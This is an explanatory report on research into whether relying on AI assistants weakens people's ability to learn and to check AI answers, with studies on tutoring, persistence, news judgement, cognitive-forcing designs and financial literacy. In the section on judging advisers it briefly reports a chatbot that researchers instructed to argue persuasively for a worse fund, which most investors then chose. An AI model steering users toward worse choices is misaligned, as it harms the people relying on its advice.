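The hints largely prevented the harm. Pupils with the hint-giving chatbot more than doubled their practice grades but did no better in the exam than pupils who used a textbook. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* adds that even high-achieving pupils who used AI were too optimistic about what they had learned.

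AI help can produce better results than this. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people, in which those who received mathematics hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17% and those who received no help improved by 1.85%. The control group in Turkey, however, had a textbook, so AI help may well be better than no help without being better than ordinary study.

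### Who gains and who loses

In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn more from an AI that gives away less. They had 132 adults solve logic puzzles, each with a few clues about the order of six objects. People worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without the option of AI help, then alone again. The AI revealed the correct position of either one object or three, and each request took a fifth of a point off their score if they went on to solve the puzzle.

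People who had the less informative AI did no better than the control group while they could use it, and somewhat worse afterwards, although that difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). Wu and colleagues suspect that the small hint interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. The AI that revealed three positions helped people while they had it and, on average, did no harm afterwards.

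That average combines different results for people who started out strong and people who started out weak. The table gives the number of objects each half placed correctly per minute in the final phase.

| | No AI earlier | AI that revealed three positions |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger half | 4.82 | 5.19 |
| Weaker half | 3.36 | 2.63 |

The stronger half of participants did about 8% better than similar people without AI, and the weaker half did about 22% worse. Weaker participants asked for help with 37% of the puzzles, compared with 22% for stronger ones, and spent less of their time thinking alone. But they were more likely to say they had found a strategy. Similarly, people who already had more financial literacy reported larger gains from the lessons on money that ChatGPT wrote.

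Each cell of this table has only about 20 people, so the split needs repeating with a larger sample. Wu and colleagues also compared people who asked for help often with people who started out equally good but never asked. In the final phase, the frequent askers placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly on average, compared with 4.99 for those who never asked, and took about 37 seconds longer per puzzle. People who asked only occasionally did at least as well as those who never asked. Here too, people chose how often to ask, so the frequent askers may have done worse because they were less interested in solving puzzles.

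### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied persistence as well as skill. They recruited 1,222 US adults for three randomised experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In each, half the people had GPT-5 available beside the problems for roughly ten minutes. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. People could skip any problem.

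| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. They therefore excluded about 25% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, which left more weak solvers among the AI users. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a test taken before anyone had AI. The effect on problems solved fell from 0.42 to 0.19 SD, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

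Giving up explains only part of the loss. In the first experiment, people who had used AI attempted 80% of the problems and solved 57%, or 71% of those they attempted. The control group attempted 89% and solved 73%, or 82% of those they attempted. If the AI users had also skipped only 11% of the problems and solved the rest at the same rate as before, they would have solved about 63% of all the problems, and the gap would have shrunk from 16 points to 10. By this calculation, skipping accounts for roughly two-fifths of the gap in all three experiments. This is probably an overestimate, since people tend to skip the problems they find hardest. Much of the remaining gap may come from missed practice, because the control group had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems themselves.

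The loss was largest among people who said they had mostly used the AI to get answers. They made up 61% of the AI group in the second experiment and solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and those who had not used the AI at all solved 89%. The three groups had done about equally well on the initial test, but they may have differed in how motivated they were.

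Everybody received the same pay however many problems they solved, so skipping problems didn't reduce it. Someone who has just watched an AI solve fraction problems instantly might reasonably see no point in doing three more by hand, which is different from being unable to persist when it matters. Even so, lower persistence could harm everyday oversight more than we would expect from these numbers, because checking an answer is optional.

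### Judging the news for a month

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing whether AI use makes people worse at spotting falsehoods. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news photographs with headlines were real or fake. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed the same items with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged four new items alone.

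The chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average while people used it. But on the new items at the end of each session, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the fourth week than in the first session.

MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline from before the study started, but both tests compared came straight after a long conversation with the chatbot. When people were tested before using the chatbot that day, accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the month, with a margin of error from a 15.3-point drop to a 1.7-point gain. People therefore seem to have recovered at least partly between sessions. Tiredness, or a temporary habit of relying on the chatbot, could explain much of the larger drop.

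People's accuracy on fake items at the end of the sessions fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while their accuracy on real items hardly changed. In terms of checking AI answers, their catch rate fell and their false alarm rate stayed about the same. If they had only become more trusting, their false alarm rate should have fallen too, so this looks more like a loss of sensitivity.

The study had no comparison group, though, so nobody can tell whether the chatbot caused it. People who judged news for a month without AI might also have become bored and careless. Of the 105 people who started, 38 dropped out or failed attention checks. The researchers had also removed every item that the chatbot got wrong, so people were learning to rely on a chatbot that never made a mistake. They might have stayed more alert if it had made visible mistakes.

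About a quarter of the participants were sceptical at the start of the month but said by the end that the chatbot had taught them to spot false information. Rani and colleagues contrast this with the group's falling accuracy. They do not show that these participants became less accurate, but the result resembles the overconfidence of the pupils in Turkey.

### Doing a task and checking an answer

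Most of these studies measured whether people could do a task alone, which is not the same as catching somebody else's mistake.

| Study | What people did without AI | Did it test spotting errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Rani and colleagues | Told real news from fake | Yes, but not errors in AI answers |
| Shen and Tamkin | Took a quiz on new code | Partly, in the debugging questions |
| Polish and Norwegian doctors | Looked for growths in the bowel | Indirectly |
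| Bastani and colleagues | Sat a mathematics exam | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Solved fractions and answered reading questions | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Solved logic puzzles | No |

Whether people can still check answers they would struggle to work out themselves depends on the task. To check a fraction, people more or less have to work it out again, so someone who can no longer do fractions can't check them either. A doctor who can't find small growths alone will not notice the ones the AI misses. In the logic puzzles, finding the right order of six objects takes a minute or more, but anyone can check a proposed order against the clues. Someone who had become much slower at solving the puzzles might still catch nearly every wrong solution.

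The saver's choice is more like the puzzle. A saver can compare two funds' fees without knowing how to pick a fund from a long list or calculate 30 years of growth, so AI use could weaken many of the saver's other financial skills without affecting this check.

None of these studies directly tested people's ability to check AI advice. To do so, researchers could randomly give some people an assistant for several months and others none, then show both groups a mixture of right and wrong recommendations. They would need to record how often people rejected right recommendations as well as how often they caught wrong ones, since people who had never used the assistant might reject more of its advice because they were not used to it.

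### Whether the loss lasts

The short experiments show that people learn less from a task when AI does it for them. Whether this causes lasting harm is much less certain. Bastani and colleagues tested pupils in the same session as their practice, and the programmers, puzzle solvers and fraction solvers took their final tests within minutes or so of using AI. None of these researchers reported testing people again weeks later. By then, people who had worked without AI would have forgotten some of what they had learned, so the gap might have narrowed. Liu and colleagues warn that the effects of daily use could be profound if they build up over months or years, but their experiments can't show whether they do.

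The longer studies have mixed results. The Norwegian doctors kept their skills for months, though that estimate has a wide margin of error, and the Polish doctors may have lost some within three months. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between shorter and longer periods of AI use. If the harm built up steadily, one might expect worse results with longer use, but such a difference is easy to miss when studies vary this much.

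Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. By the end, 22 of the 23 respondents used AI every day. On the most complex problem, only 48% gave the right answer, and people were more confident that ChatGPT's solution was correct than that they could prove it. This suggests that checking was the hard part for them, but not that AI had made them worse at it, because the survey had no control group and the respondents changed between rounds.

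No experiment here followed people who use AI for their finances. For them, deskilling is probably the smallest of the three risks. Someone who chooses a fund once in ten years gets almost no practice, so they have little skill to lose by using an assistant. They may lose more by missing what they would have learned from making the decision themselves. A person who has to work out alone why one fund charges 0.1% and another 1.1% may learn what an index fund holds, and will still know it if an assistant later recommends the wrong fund.

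## Ways to keep the ability to check

A saver could keep using the assistant and still recover some of the learning they miss. The assistant could make them think before they accept its answer, or they could practise at other times. Researchers have mostly tested whether such measures stop people from following wrong advice while the measures are in place. Few have retested people without the measures, and those who did usually ran the test in the same session.

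### Answering before seeing the advice

In an experiment that many later studies build on, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021, *To Trust or to Think*) showed 199 US adults pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first: they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

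The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Designs that made people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Together, the three designs reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions from 64% to 48%, but hardly changed overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these figures imply that people's accuracy on the questions it got right fell from about 72% to 67%. That drop may be due to chance. A real drop would mean that if the AI were wrong only 2% of the time, people would be right about 66% of the time with these designs and 71% without them.

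The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than a short wait. It also had no later test of whether people had become better judges.

Later results are less encouraging. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), 628 US adults chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. The AI was right 71% of the time. One group answered first and then read why the AI's choice was supposedly better than theirs. They followed wrong advice 59% of the time, compared with 58% for people who saw the advice and an ordinary explanation at once. The researchers suspect that an explanation aimed at a person's own answer is persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of answering first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that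 three designs of this kind did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation may not teach people much either. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) describes three earlier experiments in which people judged the nutrients in meals. People who decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation learned no more than people who found out only whether they were right. People did learn from the AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation.

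A saver can answer first without anyone's help by writing down which fund they would choose before asking the assistant. This takes a minute and may show them that they have no good reason for their choice. But if they choose the expensive fund for its past returns and the assistant agrees, they may become more certain of a mistake. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), a proposal for accountants, warns that compulsory checks can also make people more certain of their mistakes, or become a routine followed without thinking.

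### Writing down a reason

Asking people to write down why they accept or reject advice has the best evidence so far of helping them tell good advice from bad. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports an experiment in a data science course at a US university. Students wrote a short research proposal, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers had the model make four of them bad: an invented theory with fake references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of the results, and a structure unsuited to a proposal. Of the 129 students in the main comparison, half accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and half also had to write a brief reason.

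| | Flawed suggestions rejected | Sound suggestions rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click only | 35% | 19% | 0.5 |
| Click and written reason | 59% | 14% | 1.3 |

Students who had to write reasons caught more errors without rejecting more good suggestions, so they had not simply become more suspicious. Clicking through the suggestions one at a time did not have this effect. Of the students who did that, 31% accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% of those who could accept everything at once and 16% of those who had to give reasons.

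Among students who did not accept every suggestion, writing reasons raised the median time from two minutes to almost five, or about 22 seconds more per suggestion. Some of the benefit may have come from this extra time rather than the writing, and the experiment can't separate the two.

Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current assistant would produce. Students who wrote reasons rejected flawed suggestions 4.2 times as often as sound ones. If accepting a flawed suggestion is as bad as rejecting a sound one, rejecting suggestions at that ratio is better than accepting them all only when more than about 19% are flawed.

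Many of the students' reasons were also superficial, such as "worth adding". Only 14 of the 64 students rejected the invented theory and mentioned that it might be false. Some of them tried to find the source, some knew enough about learning theory to see the conflict, and others just had doubts. Another 18 rejected the theory only because it was irrelevant to their argument or contradicted it. They were right to reject it, but the same reasoning would make them reject sound evidence against their view. Tao and colleagues did not test whether students kept giving themselves reasons once nobody required it.

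The kind of question matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing before they saw its draft. Questions about the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental load. Following them with "what if" questions about changing a step worked no better. People still found the "what if" questions more helpful, so designers can't rely on users' preferences to find the best prompt.

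A saver who is advised to buy the fund with the 1.1% fee could ask what would have to be true for that to be good advice. The fund would have to offer something the cheaper one doesn't, but two funds that track the same index hold the same shares. A bank could put this question on its order page, but it has little reason to if it earns more from the expensive fund.

### Explaining why the other answer is wrong

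A contrasting explanation covers why the AI's choice is better than the one the person would probably have made, whereas most explanations cover only why the AI's choice is good. For the two funds, the AI might explain that the expensive one shows a higher average return only because it opened at a better time.

In their exercise experiment, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested explanations that contrasted the AI's choice for each fictional character with the choice they predicted an average person would make. All participants then answered five questions without AI. Those who had read the contrasting explanations got 47% right, compared with 39% for those who had read ordinary explanations and 32% for those who had no AI at any stage.

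But people followed wrong advice 58% of the time while they had the AI, with either kind of explanation. When the AI was wrong, it compared its bad choice with an even worse one, which may be why the contrast gave no protection. A contrasting explanation can therefore teach people something they can use later without protecting them from wrong advice while they use the AI. The test came immediately after the practice, so how long the benefit lasts is unknown.

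*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) tested a chatbot that raised counterarguments and asked questions contrasting right and wrong ideas, which users could ignore. The 85 participants, mostly students, each used this chatbot or one of three others to help them understand a concept and solve a puzzle about weighing coins. Those who used it scored somewhat higher than users of a plain chatbot, but the differences were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. People skipped about two-thirds of the contrasting questions.

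Another of the chatbots asked people to explain its answer back in their own words. Its users scored 2.36 out of 3 on the concept and rated their understanding at 4.32 out of 5. Users of the plain chatbot scored 1.90 but rated their understanding at 4.65. The difference in scores could be due to chance, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of explaining, because only the plain chatbot lacked quizzes and summaries. Still, explaining an answer back takes little effort and helps people find out whether they have understood it.

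### Showing people how much they hand over

Assistants can also discourage copying without withholding answers. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, had 704 people practise fractions, most of them with an assistant that gave the full solution only on request. Between problems, some saw a note on how much help they had been asking for and what this meant for their skills.

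The note roughly halved the odds that people asked for a full answer. It increased the odds of success by 51% on a later test without AI, so someone who would otherwise have got 70% right would get about 78%. The researchers also tried giving people more points for solving problems with less help, but found no evidence that this worked.

Making help more expensive may still matter in other settings. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with AI help that was either cheap or expensive to request. When everyone later worked without AI, the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 seconds for the expensive-help group and 92 for a group that had received no AI help. All three groups were equally accurate.

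### Which part a person must do

Verification Learning Theory tries to explain which part of checking a person must do to keep the skill. Trattner, an information scientist at the University of Bergen, gives the example of a claim that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who rarely exercise, when the only evidence is a trial with trained athletes. The right response is to withhold judgement, because a finding may not hold for people unlike those in the trial. A person needs to remember that rule, and not only the verdict, to use what they learned on another claim.

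The theory covers practice in which an assistant gives a verdict on each claim, the person responds, and a correct explanation from another source then names the rule. It has five steps:

1. **Trust.** The person estimates how reliable the assistant is from what they have heard and from the verdicts they have seen.
2. **Checking.** If they can complete the task by copying the verdict, they check less often the more they trust the assistant and the more effort a check takes. If the task can't be done without applying the rule, they have to check.
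3. **Learning.** Every attempt to apply the rule strengthens their memory of it, even if they get the answer wrong. Reading the explanation without trying first adds much less.
4. **Forgetting.** The memory fades between uses, but more slowly if the uses are spread out.
5. **Later use.** Months later, they judge a new claim correctly if the rule is still strong enough for them to recognise that it applies.

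So the person has to try the comparison that decides the answer before reading the explanation. A saver choosing between two funds would compare what each one holds and charges. One way to require this is to ask which change would reverse the right choice: a new fund manager, an earlier opening date or swapping the two fees. The saver can't answer that by repeating the name of the recommended fund.

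Trattner models trust with a weighted average:

perceived reliability = (k × stated reliability + correct verdicts seen) ÷ (k + all verdicts seen)

Here k is the weight a person gives the statement, measured in verdicts. Suppose someone hears that an assistant is right 80% of the time and gives this the weight of 10 verdicts (k = 10). After 20 correct verdicts in a row, they will think it is right (10 × 0.8 + 20) ÷ 30 ≈ 93% of the time, and will check less. A warning therefore loses its effect fastest when the assistant is very good.

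This leads to the odd prediction that people may learn less from an assistant that is always right than from one that makes mistakes. Trattner simulated the model with 1,000 sets of assumptions. The table shows typical results on a test taken without AI 90 days after practice.

| Practice | Share of claims people checked | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always-right assistant, verdict can be copied | 16% | (comparison group) |
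| Same, but people hear that it makes errors | 40% | 2.4 points |
| Assistant that does make errors | 57% | 3.6 points |
| Always-right assistant, question that requires a check | 100% | 5.8 points |

The simulation only works out what the theory implies, and nobody has tested the theory on people. The theory's boldest claim is that people's reason for checking makes no difference to what they learn. If so, warning people about errors should add nothing once the task requires a check. Trattner estimates that ruling out even a two-point difference would take about 530 people per group. If people learn as much from reading an explanation as from checking, all the gains in the table disappear.

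Trattner explicitly leaves everyday oversight outside the theory. When a saver asks a chatbot about funds, nobody gives them a correct explanation after each answer or tells them which rule applies. They would have to work out the explanation themselves by reading the funds' own documents.

### Refreshers, flying hours and false bombs

People can also practise without the assistant. Spreading practice out, as in Kang's quizzes on credit, is one of the better-supported ways to make learning last. Trattner cites research in which people learned to assess claims about medical treatments through school lessons or a podcast and still benefited a year later. The benefits of other ways of helping people resist false claims, such as corrections and media-literacy training, wore off within weeks or months.

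A pension provider could add one question to its yearly statement, such as which of two funds tracking the same index to choose, and print the answer and the reason below it. The question would take a minute to answer and would reach people who never ask for a lesson. Clark and colleagues' story about risk lost about half its effect in eight months, so a yearly reminder seems a reasonable starting point, but it still needs a trial.

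US rules are stricter for pilots, who can't carry passengers unless they have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days. Those who fall behind have to practise first. Because the rule applies to every pilot, its effect is hard to measure, and it doesn't test whether a pilot would notice a faulty instrument. The pilots Casner and colleagues studied were much better at flying by hand than at navigating, so practising one part of a job may do little for the others.

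Ordinary users could adopt a similar rule for tasks that come up often, though no regulator would check that they followed it. Someone who asks an assistant to compare phone contracts or check bills could do every fifth one alone first. That won't work for rare decisions, such as choosing a fund once in ten years. In those cases, they could change one detail after the assistant has answered and predict the new recommendation before asking for it. *AI to Learn 2.0* (Shintani, 2026) suggests a similar test of whether a student has understood an AI's hint, though the framework as a whole is untested.

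Airport security software adds fake images of weapons or bombs to X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener that the image was a test. Screeners therefore see what look like threats more often and get feedback that real bags seldom provide. An AI assistant could similarly plant an occasional wrong answer and correct it before the user acts.

Some evidence suggests that planting errors would make people check more. Trattner cites a 2008 study in which people who had experienced an automated aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback on a bad adviser's errors also made students warier. But planting errors might only make people more suspicious unless they are rewarded for looking up the answer.

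Planted errors suit people who make many similar decisions. A baggage screener sees hundreds of bags, but a saver might ask an assistant only ten money questions a year. If the assistant planted an error in 5% of its answers, that saver would see one every two years on average. Planting more would make the assistant less useful, and someone who closed the chat before the correction could lose money. A separate quiz with some wrong answers would be safer, and ordinary users could take it without being trained by an employer.

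### Does friction help only people who already know?

The main objection to making people stop and think, raised by Tao and colleagues, is that it may mostly help those who already know the subject. Someone who has never heard of the relevant theory can't tell that a reference is false, however long they spend writing a reason. A saver who doesn't know that fees matter might write "better past performance", buy the expensive fund and resent the extra step.

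The evidence partly supports this, but most of it concerns how much people like to think rather than what they know. In the 2021 meal experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos grouped people by how much they enjoyed mental effort. On questions the AI got wrong, the designs that made people think first raised the rate of finding the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among those who enjoyed effort and from 9% to 26% among the rest. Only the first group improved significantly at the harder task of also choosing the best replacement. The psychiatric experiment described in *AI Watchdog* also had its worst results among people who disliked effort. None of these experiments compared gains by how much people already knew about the subject, and Tao and colleagues could not do so because their students were anonymous.

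Having to think first annoys people somewhat. People in the meal experiment found the designs that required it more complex, although they did not like them significantly less. In the exercise experiment, people who had to answer first felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw a contrasting explanation straight away. Users can easily abandon a general-purpose chatbot that irritates them, so compulsory steps for every question would probably not last.

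A better approach would be to ask for a written reason only when a mistake could be expensive, and to word the prompt so that it points people to the knowledge they lack. Writing a reason for 20 answers a day would take over seven minutes at the students' pace, but 22 seconds is little time for a choice that could cost $13,800. The prompt could also be more specific than "Why are you choosing this fund?" Asking which index each fund tracks and what each one charges would direct even a saver who knows nothing about fees to the facts that settle the choice. Researchers could test this by giving savers a short quiz about funds, assigning them at random to the general prompt, the specific one or neither, and checking whether those with the lowest scores caught more bad recommendations. A year later, they could repeat the choice without any prompt to see whether the habit had lasted.

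## How much a person must know, and what else can do the checking

A prompt about which index each fund tracks and what each fund charges spares the saver some of the thinking. Other people, other software and the law could spare them more. The saver needs to know at least enough to do the rest.

### Judging the adviser instead of the advice

People have long relied on experts whose answers they can't check. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their ability, their interests, and their track records. A saver could look for all five when an AI assistant recommends a fund, but the results would be mixed.

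Arguments help most when the layperson can check them. Only a specialist could assess the claim that one fund has better managers, but anyone can look up whether both funds track the S&P 500. To accept an argument on its merits, a saver has to know that its claims are true and that they support the conclusion. A saver who can't do this can still watch how two experts argue and notice, for instance, whether one answers every objection and the other answers none. Goldman accepts answering objections as a sign of expertise but warns that a quick, smooth reply may show only polish. An AI assistant replies quickly and smoothly whether it is right or wrong. Most investors who heard GPT-5 mini argue for the worse of two made-up funds chose that fund.

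Agreement is worth little if the experts copy one another. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. However many followers there are, they add nothing to the guru's own word. A second opinion helps only if it is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. For two assistants choosing between two funds:

odds that an agreed answer is right = odds that the first assistant is right × (chance that the second agrees when the first is right ÷ chance that it agrees when the first is wrong)

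Suppose each assistant is right 80% of the time, so the odds for the first one alone are 4 to 1.

| The second assistant | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Odds that an agreed answer is right | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes its errors independently | 80% | 20% | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Shares many of the first one's errors | 90% | 60% | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Always gives the same answer | 100% | 100% | 4 to 1 | 80% |

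Assistants from different companies are probably closest to the middle row, because they learn from much of the same text. ChatGPT and Copilot both failed to notice the wrong ISA allowance in the test by Which?, and most of the nine models in the King's Business School comparison recommended more cautious portfolios than human advisers did.

Credentials also mean less for an assistant than for a person. Someone who has passed a hard exam on personal finance can usually handle the basics of the whole subject, but an assistant's abilities vary more from topic to topic. GPT-5.4, for example, did far better on pensions than on debt and mortgages. A published score may also come from a paid model on its best setting, while the saver uses a free one.

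Interests are easier for a layperson to find out about, and they can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. But knowing about an interest protects people only if they also know which way it biases the advice. A saver can tell whether a chatbot belongs to a bank that sells funds, but can't see the bank's instructions to it, and the investors who knew that a participant playing the bank would profit from their choice still followed its chatbot.

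Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only an expert can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but everyone there will be able to see it on the day. Savers can check advice on a savings account in this way, since they soon find out whether the account exists. With a 30-year investment, the developer will have replaced the model many times before the result is in, so the saver will have a track record for a model nobody uses any more. Auditors such as Saturn can do better by asking hundreds of questions whose answers they already know, although an average pass rate doesn't show whether any one answer is right.

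Goldman calls the overall picture "decidedly mixed". A 2024 reply, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic and doubts that laypeople can reliably judge between experts at all. It also rejects the alternative of laypeople settling the question themselves, because experts have so much more training.

That is fair for a dispute between two physicists, but many everyday decisions are much simpler. Once the saver knows that funds tracking the same index hold the same shares, they can judge the advice by looking up two facts that are available to anyone, which is easier than judging the adviser.

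### A second AI, a professional, a default or a rule

Organisations don't usually leave AI oversight to one untrained person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for overseeing high-risk uses, such as detecting bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist might correct a single report, developers would look for problems across many reports, and a compliance officer would enforce the rules. According to the framework, catching an error depends on how detectable it is, how capable the overseer is, and whether the overseer can do anything about it.

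A saver at home can only do the equivalent of the radiologist's job, and has to do it without the training. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm but not the means to do it. A notice that tells users to check important answers, but not what to check, comes close to doing the same.

Savers can get some of the missing support elsewhere.

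| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss | What the saver must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second AI | Random slips, and sales pitches built into the first assistant | Errors both models share, and facts the saver left out | Ask a neutral question, and look up the facts if the answers differ |
| A human professional | Missing personal details, and rules with many exceptions | Bad advice that earns the professional money | Decide when to pay for help, and ask how the professional earns money |
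| A safe default | Poor choices by people who would rather not choose | Advice to leave the default | Notice when an assistant suggests leaving it |
| Product regulation | Products that are bad for almost everyone | Legal products that don't suit this person | Check that the product fits their needs |

A second AI is most useful for checking a seller's chatbot. GPT-5 mini promoted the worse fund only because the researchers had told it to. A customer could therefore catch most of a bank chatbot's bad recommendations by asking an assistant that the bank doesn't control. A second AI should also help against fraud, which the models in Powdthavee's experiment recognised better than people did.

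For ordinary mistakes, disagreement between assistants is more informative to the saver than agreement. In the middle row of the earlier table, the first assistant gives 20 wrong answers and 80 right ones in every 100, and the second would contradict 8 of each. When the two disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the saver has good reason to look up the fees. But the other 12 wrong answers would go unnoticed, because both assistants would give them. A saver who begins the second conversation with "I've been told to buy this fund" may lose some of the benefit of asking a second assistant, since it might go along with the suggestion.

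A good human adviser catches a different sort of error by asking questions. A pensions specialist would probably have asked the retired woman about her husband's age and health, which her chatbot overlooked. But advisers have their own interests, and those in the study by Mullainathan and colleagues tried to talk clients out of cheap index funds. Paying a flat fee for an hour's advice removes the adviser's most obvious reason to recommend an expensive fund.

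Defaults require the least knowledge. Fernandes and colleagues recommend them when most people need the same thing. For example, an employer can put employees' pension savings into a cheap, diversified fund unless they choose another. An assistant's error then does harm only if it leads someone to switch. Savers can also judge a fund the assistant recommends by asking what it offers that the default doesn't. But if the employer chooses an expensive default, the mistake affects everyone.

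Regulation can limit the damage even when no one notices the error. If a regulator capped index fund fees at 0.3% a year, the most expensive legal fund would leave the saver with about $52,800 after 30 years. The worst recommendation would then cost the saver about $3,100 instead of $13,800. Firms might respond by adding other charges, though, and a fee cap wouldn't help someone deciding when to claim a pension.

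All four checks require the saver to do something, even if only to notice that a decision matters enough to ask about. How much governments and schools expect people to know already is a separate question.

### The standards that exist

The most widely used test of financial literacy has three questions, which researchers call the Big Three. People must say whether $100 earning 2% a year will have grown to more than $102 after five years, whether savings that earn 1% will buy more or less after a year in which prices rise by 2%, and whether shares in one company are usually safer than a fund that holds shares in many companies. Kaiser and Lusardi (2024) explain in *Financial Literacy and Financial Education* that the questions cover broad concepts so that researchers can use them in many countries. In most countries, at most half of the population understands these concepts.

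In 2021, 29% of US adults answered all three correctly, according to Stanford IFDM, a research group on financial decision-making. Among people under 35, only 14% did. The rate has probably changed little since. The FINRA Foundation, which runs the underlying survey, found that 27% of people answered at least five of seven questions correctly on a longer quiz in 2024, compared with 28% in 2021.

More recent results are no better. In the January 2026 survey by Yakoboski and colleagues, 48% of adults knew that savings earning 2% lose buying power when inflation is 3%, and 54% knew that a fund of many companies' shares is typically safer than shares in one company. The average score was 46% on the new eight-question test in TIAA Institute and GFLEC's *The P-Fin 8 Index* (2026).

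None of the Big Three questions is about fees. Someone can answer all three correctly and still buy the fund that charges 1.1%, and someone who fails the inflation question may still know to take the cheaper fund. The questions also don't test whether people reject a wrong recommendation. The full 28-question test comes a little closer, with several questions on recognising appropriate sources and advice. Men answered 50% of those correctly and women 45%.

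One competence in a new international AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools is deciding whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI produces. *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026) describes how the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the European Commission drew up the framework. They published the final version in June 2026, after more than 2,000 people had commented on a draft.

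The OECD and European Union's framework, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), divides this competence into three levels. At the basic level, pupils learn why and how to verify AI output, for example by comparing an AI's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher taught them. At the intermediate level, they check an AI's restaurant recommendations against other sources. Advanced pupils use trusted sources to check several AI accounts of a historical event and argue for the one they would include in a report.

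These exercises are sensible, but each gives the pupil something to check against. The teacher has already explained the right method, or the class knows to look for restaurants that have closed. A saver at forty has to work out alone that they should look at the fee. A pupil could therefore do well in these lessons and still miss the expensive fund, because the framework teaches a general habit and leaves the facts to other subjects.

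The framework has no exam, but the OECD plans one that may overlap with it. Media & Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy* reports that the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds will include simulated social media and generative AI tools in 2029. The test would measure everyday oversight much better if it recorded how often pupils reject correct answers as well as wrong ones.

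The European Union also imposes a legal duty on AI literacy, but recently weakened it. The EU's AI Act originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed this to a duty to support the development of AI literacy, and companies don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. Lawmakers said the stricter duty didn't suit every company and burdened small ones in particular. The law firm Cooley dates the change to 27 July 2026. A European board of AI regulators must now recommend common objectives, which could eventually make the duty more specific.

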